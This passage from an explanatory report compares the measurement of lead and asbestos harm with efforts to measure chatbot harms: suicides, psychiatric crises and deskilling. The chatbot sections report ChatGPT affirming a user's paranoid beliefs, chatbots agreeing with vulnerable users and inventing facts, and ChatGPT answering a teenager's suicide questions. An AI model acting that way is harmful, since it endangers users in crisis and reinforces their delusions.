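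The total is given to nine digits, but the method is much less precise than that. McFarland and colleagues published margins of error for the number of people in each band, but the slope of 2.70 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.66 to 3.74. If the total is proportional to the slope, that uncertainty alone gives a range from about 510 million to 1.1 billion points. The generation with the largest estimated loss also grew up before the national blood measurements began. Even the low end is a very large loss, so the estimate is precise enough to show the scale of the harm, but not to detect a small change in it.

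### How EPA priced the harm

EPA cut the lead permitted in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.10 grams to 0.50 in July 1985, and to 0.10 in January 1986. Schwartz and colleagues had to compare the rule's costs and benefits in dollars, long before anyone had a national total of lost IQ points. They measured harm by counting children with more than 25 µg/dL of lead in their blood, and predicted that the rule would prevent 172,000 such cases in 1986.

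They valued each case by what it would cost to treat the child and help with schoolwork:

- **Medical care:** Every child would need $100 of follow-up, 70% would need $800 of further tests and visits, and a few would need drugs to remove the lead, at $2,500 a course. The average came to about $900.
- **Extra teaching:** One child in five would need three years of part-time special education at $4,290 a year, an average of about $2,600.

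The total was $3,500 per child, or about $600 million for 1986. Many of these children would never be diagnosed, let alone treated. Schwartz and colleagues assumed that the burden on an untreated child was at least as large as the cost of treatment.

They also roughly estimated the IQ points saved. If each of the 52,000 children whom the rule would keep below 30 µg/dL avoided losing four points, the gain in 1986 would be about 200,000 points. They considered this estimate more speculative and left it out of the dollar total. The method counted no gain for a child whose level fell from 20 to 10 µg/dL, although the later research suggests that such a child would gain nearly two points.

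Refiners' costs for 1986 were $608 million, almost the same as the estimated benefit to children. Leaded petrol corrodes exhaust pipes and fouls spark plugs, so the rule also saved $914 million on car maintenance. Those savings alone exceeded the refiners' costs, so the rule could pass a cost-benefit test without anyone putting a dollar value on an IQ point.

Later analysts counted lost IQ points directly, and some converted them into lost earnings. In 2008 EPA estimated that a tighter standard for lead in air could save about 400,000 IQ points. *Lead-Based Decorative Paints* describes a study led by Leonardo Trasande that valued one point at 2% of a child's lifetime earnings and put the annual cost to low- and middle-income countries at $977 billion.

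### Poverty, small studies and the meaning of a point

Poorer children tend to have more lead in their blood. *A Case Study of Environmental Injustice*, about the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, describes American surveys that found higher levels in low-income families and rented homes. Poverty may also lower these children's IQ scores in other ways, so comparing scores by lead level alone would count some of the effects of poverty as effects of lead.

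Lanphear and colleagues found a slope of 4.66 before adjusting for the children's homes and mothers and 2.70 afterward, so family background accounted for about 42% of the apparent effect. Something they did not measure could account for more of it, and they mention depression in mothers as a possibility.

Few of the Boston children were poor, and their mothers had an average IQ of 124 and about 15 years of education. Bellinger, Stiles and Needleman (1992) found that each extra 10 µg/dL of blood lead at age two was associated with an IQ 5.8 points lower at age ten, which is hard to blame on poverty. The studies agree less about when the harm happens than about the harm itself. In Boston, blood lead at other ages showed no significant link to IQ, whereas in the pooled data the measurement closest to the test predicted IQ best.

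Animal experiments provide stronger evidence against this objection, because researchers decide which animals receive lead and family income can't affect the results. *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese* cites many studies of animals and people that found lasting mental deficits even at doses too low to cause visible poisoning. The experiments can't establish how many IQ points a child loses, but they make it unlikely that poverty explains the whole association.

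Another problem in the 1980s was that many studies found no statistically significant effect. Schwartz and colleagues calculated that one of the larger studies, with 300 children, had a 62% chance of missing a real loss of two points. They combined six studies, all of which had found lower scores in the high-lead group, and concluded that chance would produce such a pattern less than once in 200 times. But they left out three studies with mostly small or insignificant effects, because those studies reported too little data to include. And if poverty had distorted all six studies in the same direction, combining them would not have removed the distortion.

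Critics also questioned the statistical analyses. In 1983 an EPA review panel asked Needleman to reanalyse the study of teeth with different statistical models, and the association remained. Ernhart, originally one of the investigators on the pooled analysis, objected to it. Among children whose blood lead had never reached 10 µg/dL, only one of the four measures of exposure showed a significant association with IQ. Lanphear and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that the whole team, including Ernhart, had agreed in advance to focus on whichever measure best predicted IQ.

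Agreeing in advance on how to choose a measure protects against picking one to suit the conclusion, but the best predictor still tends to give a large estimate. Here, all four measures showed a loss, ranging from 4.4 to 7.1 points across the middle 90% of exposures. The slope stayed between 2.36 and 2.94 when any one study site was left out. The evidence is weakest at the lowest exposure levels, the focus of Ernhart's criticism.

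One IQ point makes no visible difference to a particular child, and test scores vary by more than that from day to day. But in *Brain Tax* (2012), Holtcamp explains that a loss doctors would call clinically insignificant can still be a substantial burden when it is common. According to *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*, earlier estimates of the disease caused by lead counted a lost IQ point only if it took a child below 70, the usual criterion for intellectual disability.

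The total depends heavily on the unit counted. In the example of a million children who each lose 4.3 points, suppose their scores would otherwise have averaged 100 with the usual spread. About 23,000 would have scored below 70 without the lead, and about 44,000 do with it. From the same scores, one researcher could report 4.3 million lost points and another could report 21,000 extra cases of disability. The second number is easier to understand, but it leaves out a child who falls from 110 to 106.

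### Asbestos and the records of a trade union

Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is much easier to trace. It is a signature harm, meaning that it has almost no other cause. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), Selikoff, Churg and Hammond found four mesotheliomas among 255 deaths of insulation workers. The disease was so rare that even four cases were striking.

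Someone still has to recognise the disease. Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman followed 17,800 insulation workers for ten years and identified 175 deaths from mesothelioma (*Mortality Experience of Insulation Workers in the United States and Canada*, 1979). Death certificates showed 104 of these, and the researchers found the others by checking autopsy reports, tissue samples and hospital records.

Asbestos also causes ordinary lung cancer, which looks the same in an insulation worker as in a smoker who has never touched asbestos. Researchers therefore had to estimate these deaths statistically, using a list of people who had worked with asbestos and a baseline death rate for comparison.

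For their 1964 study, Selikoff and colleagues used the insulation workers' union's records to list all 632 men who belonged to its New York and Newark branches at the end of 1942. They traced every man for twenty years, including those who left the trade. Starting from a complete list avoided a weakness of earlier research based on autopsies, which doctors were more likely to perform on unusual cases. The union's files showed when each man had started work, and its welfare fund recorded where and when members died. An employer's files would have been much less useful, because fewer than one in ten of these men stayed with a single company throughout his career.

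To estimate how many deaths to expect, the researchers counted the years the men had lived at each age, starting twenty years after they first handled asbestos. They multiplied these by the death rates of white American men of the same age in the same period. This predicted 6.6 deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining, but there were 45. The excess was about 38 deaths, or 85% of the total.

Smoking was the obvious alternative explanation, but the researchers did not know how much the dead men had smoked. They calculated that if every man in the country had smoked at least a pack a day, the national death rate from lung cancer would have been about 3.4 times as high. The insulation workers' rate was 6.8 times the national rate, so even heavy smoking by all of them could explain only part of the excess.

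Later work showed that smoking and asbestos multiply each other's effects. Selikoff's team estimated that insulators who smoked were more than 90 times as likely to die of lung cancer as people with neither exposure, according to the Insulators Union's *Updating the Selikoff Insulator Cohort mortality information*. Many of the men who died would have lived if they had avoided either tobacco or asbestos. Their deaths belong in the total for each cause, just as an overdose death involving both fentanyl and cocaine is counted under each drug.

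Because these diseases take so long to appear, a researcher who stopped after fifteen years could have accurately reported that the workers were in good health. Selikoff and colleagues also followed 833 men who had started work between 1943 and 1962. During their first twenty years of work, 23 of them died, when national rates predicted about 40. Men fit enough for building work are healthier than average, and asbestos had not yet had time to kill many of them. In the next stretch of their working lives, 8 died of lung cancer, when 1.8 such deaths were expected.

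### What made the lead estimate possible

Lead was easier to study than asbestos because researchers could measure the dose inside the body, however it got there. For asbestos, they had to rely on the date a man started work, since hardly anyone measured the dust before the mid-1960s. That was enough to identify the cause but gave only a crude idea of how the risk rose with the dose. Chat logs might provide a comparable exposure record for AI, although time spent with a chatbot is further removed from any harm than lead in the blood is.

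The researchers also had an IQ test whose purpose had changed little for decades, but they could not simply compare scores between countries. The people who adapted the test for Yugoslavia removed some culturally specific questions without replacing them, which lowered the scores, so Lanphear and colleagues had to allow for differences between sites. They also could not look for a fall in the national average, because test publishers reset the average to 100 when they revise an IQ test, which would hide a loss shared equally by a whole generation. Tests of skill among AI users would likewise need to stay comparable while the skills that people value are changing.

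Researchers could detect the loss only by comparing children with more and less lead in their blood, and for a long time very few children had low levels. In *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975), a study of children near a smelter, the comparison group averaged 27 µg/dL, nearly eight times the 3.5 at which American health officials now consider a child's level unusually high. McFarland and colleagues estimate that every American born between 1966 and 1975 had more than 5 µg/dL in early childhood. Thirty years after the smelter study, the pooled analysis had only 103 children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5, and 69 of them came from Rochester, New York. Much of the evidence about low doses came after governments began removing lead from petrol, because until then there were too few children with low levels to study.

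Finally, lead is an element, so a microgram in a child's blood in 1950 was chemically identical to one in 1990, and McFarland and colleagues could reasonably apply one curve to people born decades apart. Asbestos was a little less constant, because insulation manufacturers began adding a second type of the mineral in the 1930s. Selikoff and colleagues had to check whether men who had worked with both types from the start were falling ill sooner. They found no sign that these men were, but the comparison needed more than thirty years of records. Researchers studying chatbots would have to repeat that check with each new model before they could treat years of use as exposure to a single cause.

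## Deaths and psychiatric crises linked to chatbots

Of the harms people attribute to chatbots, suicide is the most like an overdose death. A coroner or medical examiner investigates each suicide, and CDC publishes the national total. But there is no agreed rule for deciding which of those deaths a chatbot caused, and no firm baseline for how many users would have died anyway. Psychiatric crises are harder to count because they have no equivalent of a death certificate. Psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and mania, a state of extreme energy and poor judgement, can develop over weeks, and some people who have them never see a doctor.

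### Cases and lawsuits

In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents for fatal and near-fatal cases and sorted them into five categories. The largest was robots, with more than 50 incidents, over 30 of them fatal accidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving cars. The others were essential services such as policing and welfare, hazardous guidance such as bad navigation directions, algorithmic recommendations, and conversational agents. Only two cases were suicides in which people suspected that a chatbot had played a part.

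That number soon went out of date, because Tuovinen ran the survey's search of the academic literature in March 2025 and most of the deaths behind the lawsuits against OpenAI came later. News reports and court papers now describe well over a dozen suicides after conversations with chatbots, but no public agency keeps a total.

Lawsuits are easier to count, but their number doesn't show how many people died. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. Eight state attorneys general announced suits of their own the same day. Of the three new cases that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced together, only one concerns a death, that of a 15-year-old. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims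 about safety, which they can argue without establishing how many people died.

Other deaths never reach a court. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had instructed it to act as a therapist, and her human therapist had not known she was suicidal. Her parents decided not to sue, so a count of lawsuits would omit her death. Any other count of chatbot-linked deaths would also have omitted it if nobody had opened the laptop.

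A proper count would also need a definition of which cases to include. Would-be cases include a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had reportedly affirmed his paranoid beliefs, and a teenager who died of an accidental overdose after asking it about drugs. Existing databases don't resolve this, because they count incidents of any size. Entries in the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* listing include both a single family's loss and OpenAI's estimates for hundreds of thousands of users a week.

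### Psychiatric notes in Denmark

Hospital records can capture crises that don't end in death. Danish researchers searched more than 10 million notes on nearly 54,000 patients who had been in contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found the terms in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and agreed that 38 patients had possibly been harmed by using a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

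The 38 cases are almost certainly an undercount. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use, and only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned chatbots, which must be far below the share who used them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*. Cases became more frequent over time, but Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from staff paying more attention to the technology.

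The count of 38 may also be too high, because the researchers included any patient whose chatbot use *potentially* contributed to illness. They stress that they have not shown a causal link, and some of these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The study is good evidence that doctors are seeing such cases, but it can't establish how common they are or how many were caused by chatbots.

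Some psychiatrists now use the term "AI psychosis" for delusional thinking associated with intensive chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that it arises when a vulnerable person spends a lot of time with a system that tends to agree with its users and sometimes invents facts. People with psychosis have long built their delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television, so the subject of a delusion is a poor guide to its cause. A delusion about a chatbot is therefore not a signature harm of chatbots in the way that mesothelioma is of asbestos.

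Individual cases often have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. The paper recommends that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what. If they did so routinely, hospitals would have the exposure record that the Danish notes lacked.

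### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI can observe far more people than any hospital can, but it knows much less about each of them. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for emotional attachment to ChatGPT is also 0.15%.

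Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites a figure of 800 million weekly users from OpenAI's chief executive. On that basis, the first share is about 560,000 people a week and the second about 1.2 million. These numbers shouldn't be added together, because OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one type of risk. Multiplying them by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, since the same person may write to ChatGPT about suicide week after week.

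The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 users are planning suicide. A system that detects 80 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users will flag about 180 people, more than half of them wrongly, and the estimated share will be nearly twice the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it does not give the false positive rate. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

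Even a perfect count of the people in crisis who write to ChatGPT would not show how many are in crisis because of it. Suicidal behaviour is common enough that any product with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from people in crisis. About 2.9 million Americans aged 12 or over, roughly 1%, reported attempting suicide in 2024, according to *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues.

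OpenAI also estimated that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That is encouraging, but it measures ChatGPT's replies, and nobody knows how many deaths the better replies prevented. OpenAI also doesn't publish these figures regularly. In August 2026, NPR was still using the October 2025 estimate for suicidal planning.

### What a transcript can establish

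A chat log is unusually strong evidence of a person's contact with a chatbot because it preserves what both wrote, word for word. Investigators don't have to rely on a grieving family's memory. But the log is much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the death or crisis, because that depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

An English inquest in March 2026 shows how hard it is to attribute a death to a chatbot. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old boy had asked ChatGPT about suicide in the hours before he died. The chatbot is designed to suggest a helpline, but it answered his questions. The court also heard about a culture of bullying at his former school, which had been a "formative" factor in his difficulties. Police could establish when he used ChatGPT and what it replied, but not whether he would have lived if it had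 refused, since he might have searched elsewhere or the crisis might have passed.

Rottenberg's mother suspects that having a chatbot to confide in kept her daughter from confiding in friends, parents or her therapist. If so, the harm came from conversations that never took place, which no log could record. The log fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that Rottenberg was too ashamed to tell anyone and would have stayed silent without ChatGPT. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she ever called.

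A chat log that shows a chatbot encouraging a hesitating person shortly before their death is stronger evidence that the chatbot made a difference than a log that shows the person looking up recipes weeks earlier. A jury could weigh such details and reasonably conclude that a chatbot caused a particular death.

Doctors who judge whether antibiotic resistance killed a patient know roughly how often similar patients recover when the antibiotics work. Nobody knows as well how often people survive a suicidal crisis when no chatbot is involved, so deciding whether to attribute a particular death to a chatbot depends much more on the judgement of whoever reads the chat log.

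### What death records leave out

When an American dies by suicide, the underlying cause on the death certificate is assigned an ICD-10 code from X60 to X84, which identifies the method. None of these codes covers chatbot use. In *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues write that national death-certificate data contain no detailed information about the circumstances leading up to a death.

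The CDC created the National Violent Death Reporting System to fill this gap. Trained staff in each state read the death certificate, the coroner's or medical examiner's report and the police report. They record hundreds of coded variables and write two short narratives of what happened. Forsberg and colleagues had information about the circumstances of 37,491 suicides in 2022. A problem with an intimate partner had preceded 23.5% of these deaths, and a physical health problem 19.1%.

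The circumstances they discuss don't include chatbot use, but their data end only a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is unclear whether CDC has since added a field for it. The existing fields are also hard to apply to chatbots. One records whether the person had told another person, such as a partner or friend, that they intended to die, and it isn't obvious how to code someone who told only ChatGPT.

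A new field would help only if investigators looked for chatbot use, just as the opioid figures depend on someone ordering a toxicology test. Investigators would need to unlock the dead person's phone, find the right app and read possibly hundreds of pages of conversations. If they left the field blank, researchers could not tell whether the person had never used a chatbot or nobody had checked.

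Researchers can search the narratives for information that the system does not code. It has no variable for loneliness, so Walker (2025) used language-processing software to find signs of it in the text. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) used narratives of 29,124 youth suicides from 2013 to 2022 to identify online activities that may have contributed. Researchers could search later narratives for chatbots in much the same way. The resulting count would be a minimum, because it would include only deaths in which an investigator found chatbot use and thought it worth mentioning.

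They would also have to wait for the records, because state programmes have 16 months after the end of a calendar year to complete them. The file on a death in January 2026 may not be complete until the end of April 2028, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model that the person used.

### How many users would have died anyway

Suppose investigators did check every phone. They would find ChatGPT on a great many of them, even if it had never influenced anyone. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's weekly users die at the same rate, and the chatbot has no effect, the expected number of deaths is:

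*800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year*

That is nearly 1,400 a week. These people would all have been regular users, so many would have opened ChatGPT in their last few days.

The 72,000 is a rough baseline, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world. They may be younger, richer or lonelier than average, and each difference could change the suicide rate. At the 2022 American rate of 14.8 per 100,000, about 118,000 of them would die by suicide each year. The baseline is therefore uncertain by tens of thousands of deaths, far more than the number of known cases.

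Coincidence could also produce many distressing transcripts. In the American data for 2022, where the circumstances of a suicide were known, the person had told someone of their intention in about 20% of cases. If the same share of the 72,000 told ChatGPT, there would be more than 14,000 such transcripts a year, even with a chatbot that had no effect on anyone's risk. The chatbot would have replied badly in some of them, and families who read those would understandably blame it.

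This calculation doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised their users' risk of suicide by 1%, they would cause 720 extra deaths a year, many times the number that have reached the news or the courts. About 99% of the users who died would have died anyway, and someone reading their chat logs would struggle to identify the other 1%. The known cases are compatible with a death toll in the hundreds or thousands, and also with a much smaller one.

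Researchers could learn much more by comparing people who died by suicide with people who did not than by reading only the chat logs of the dead. They might match each of a few hundred suicides with several living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, then find out how all of them had used chatbots. If those who died had used chatbots more, or in different ways, that would be evidence of an effect. It would not be conclusive, because people may turn to chatbots more as their condition worsens.

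### Why the national total is a blunt instrument

Another approach is to ignore the logs and watch whether suicides rise as more people use chatbots. Singichetti and colleagues give the American total for 2024 as 48,824. If each death happened independently, the number would vary by chance from year to year even with no change in the underlying risk. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of that variation, is roughly the square root of the count:

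*√48,824 ≈ 221*

A rise in annual US suicides usually has to be about two standard deviations, or 440 deaths, before statisticians will rule out chance. If chatbots caused 100 suicides a year in the United States, that would be a terrible toll for a consumer product, but it would be less than half of one standard deviation. Even if we knew exactly how many suicides to expect without chatbots, detecting the excess would take almost 20 years of data.

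In practice we don't know how many deaths to expect, because the underlying risk changes too. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, the suicide rate rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and researchers still disagree about why. Changes that large would hide a chatbot effect of a fraction of one per cent, and analysts could easily mistake the effect of a change in the economy or in access to treatment for an effect of AI.

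Extra deaths would be easier to detect if the harm fell mostly on a small group. The violent-death system recorded about 1,430 suicides of children under 18 in 2022. The standard deviation expected by chance is the square root of that number, about 38, so 100 extra deaths would be more than two and a half standard deviations. Analysts would notice such a rise within a year or two, but would still have to find its cause.

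### Emergency visits from 2021 to 2025

Suicide attempts are much more common than suicides, so chance affects their rate less. Singichetti and colleagues used records from 3,184 emergency departments, which reported 833,335 visits for suspected suicide attempts from 2021 to 2025. Over those years, hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots regularly, while these visits fell from 16.6 to 15.5 per 10,000 emergency visits.

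That fall is less reassuring than it looks. The average number of visits for suspected attempts actually rose slightly, from 13,668 to 13,889 a month. Their share fell because visits for other reasons rose faster. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, however, the number itself went down:

| Monthly average, ages 12–17 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits for suspected suicide attempts | 3,800 | 3,225 | 3,295 |
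| Emergency visits for any reason | 381,394 | 440,170 | 417,568 |
| Suspected attempts per 10,000 visits | 99.6 | 73.3 | 78.9 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the last two columns, teenagers' visits for suspected attempts increased by only about 2%. Their share of emergency visits rose mostly because emergency visits overall fell by 5%, so the higher share is little reason to blame chatbots for a new rise in attempts.

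The trends are reasonable evidence against a very large effect on teenagers. If chatbots had doubled attempts among young people, a fall of 13% since 2021 would be very hard to explain. The biggest percentage increases were among people aged 55 and over, who probably use chatbots less than most people.

A smaller effect could easily go undetected in these figures. The comparison begins in 2021, when attempts among adolescents were unusually high after the disruption of the pandemic, so they were likely to fall anyway and might have fallen faster without chatbots. The records also don't show which patients used a chatbot, and they exclude people who never reached an emergency department, including many who died. If chatbots made attempts more lethal but not more frequent, deaths could rise while emergency visits stayed level.

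### Deaths that chatbots may prevent

A chatbot is available in the middle of the night, costs little or nothing, and may be easier to confide in than a relative. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes the idea of millions of people turning to AI about suicide as both horrifying and hopeful. Chatbots may help some of them get through a bad night or decide to call a crisis line.

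The evidence for this is thin. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* cites evaluations suggesting that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots built for mental health, may ease depression and anxiety. It describes the research as preliminary, and easing symptoms does not necessarily prevent deaths. In the Danish notes, 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or for company, compared with 38 with possible harm. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that these tools do not connect people at risk with the right kind of help.

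Deaths that a chatbot prevented are even harder to count than deaths it caused. Someone who decides to go on living leaves no death certificate, and no coroner or lawyer reads the conversation. But the number could be large, because so many people in crisis use ChatGPT. If it prevented or caused the death of one in every 10,000 of the 1.2 million people whom OpenAI's system flags in a week, that would be 120 lives saved or lost.

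National counts of deaths and emergency visits can show only the net effect of chatbots. If chatbots caused 300 suicides a year in the United States and prevented another 300, the total would not change. Lawsuits and inquests, by contrast, begin with a death, so they can uncover harm but not lives saved.

The difference matters when a company or government wants to make chatbots safer. Chatbots harm and help different people, probably in different kinds of conversation, so it may be possible to prevent some of the harm and keep the benefit. A rule that made chatbots end any conversation about suicide might save some of the people they would have harmed but abandon some they would have helped. If deaths then fell by 50, chatbots might have caused 50 fewer deaths and prevented as many as before, or caused 250 fewer and prevented 200 fewer. The second result would suggest that a better rule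 could have saved far more people.

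## Weakened skill and judgement

A lost skill goes unrecorded unless someone tests the person, and even then a single test may not be enough to recognise the loss. A suicide, by contrast, is recorded on a death certificate even when nobody knows what led to it.

Suppose a bookkeeper starts using AI to check invoices. After two years without practice, she may have lost some of her ability to spot false ones, which is called deskilling. Her trainee, who has always used AI, may never have learned to spot them. Or the AI may be so reliable that the firm was right to hand the job over, as most people have handed long division to a calculator. In each case, someone tested without AI would get a low score. To recognise deskilling, a researcher has to know how well the bookkeeper could spot false invoices before she used AI. Judging whether the firm made a sensible choice also requires knowing how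 well people and AI do the job together, and how often the AI fails.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about chatbots, which could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, in areas where chatbots still make mistakes. They warn of this risk but do not measure it. The best-known measurement is of a much narrower skill.

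### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspected polyps on the screen.

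*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

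Before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The patients may have differed in other ways, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so this is hard to check. Busier doctors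 may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

The results of colonoscopies with AI are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 22.4% of those done without AI after it was introduced and 28.4% before. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Perhaps the doctors began searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off. But a change in patients could also have lowered both figures, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

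The fall was also very uneven. The rate dropped by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, which could easily be chance. It dropped by 15.1 points among the five female doctors, who started from a high rate of 37.5% and account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. An unusually high rate tends to move back towards the average when measured again. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the two centres that started highest.

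In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may practise that part of the job less and concentrate more on others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Handing over that work would be sensible, provided that hospitals keep doctors in practice for days when the AI is off or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. The Polish team replied to this letter and other critics that their study was designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

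### A trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis more directly at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

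| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

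This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to find them.

Both studies could be right, because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the problem may be more one of attention than of skill, since doctors who are used to waiting for the AI to mark an adenoma on the screen may still be able to recognise one themselves.

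Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wider review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

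### Programmers learning a new tool

Students and junior workers may never acquire skills that experienced doctors can lose. Failure to learn a skill is easier to test in a randomised trial than loss of one, because everyone can start without the skill.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. A random half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

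The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, gives the averages in its summary as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

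Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%, about as well as the group without AI. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last a month or the AI group would catch up once they used Trio at work.

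*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which randomised how the AI behaved for nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one had AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. An ordinary chatbot can therefore improve pupils' practice results while they learn less, though better design can prevent most of the loss.

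Not every trial has found a loss of skill. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who practised with an early AI code generator did as well on an unaided test as those who practised without it, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. That tool was much weaker than today's assistants, so the result is poor evidence of their effects.

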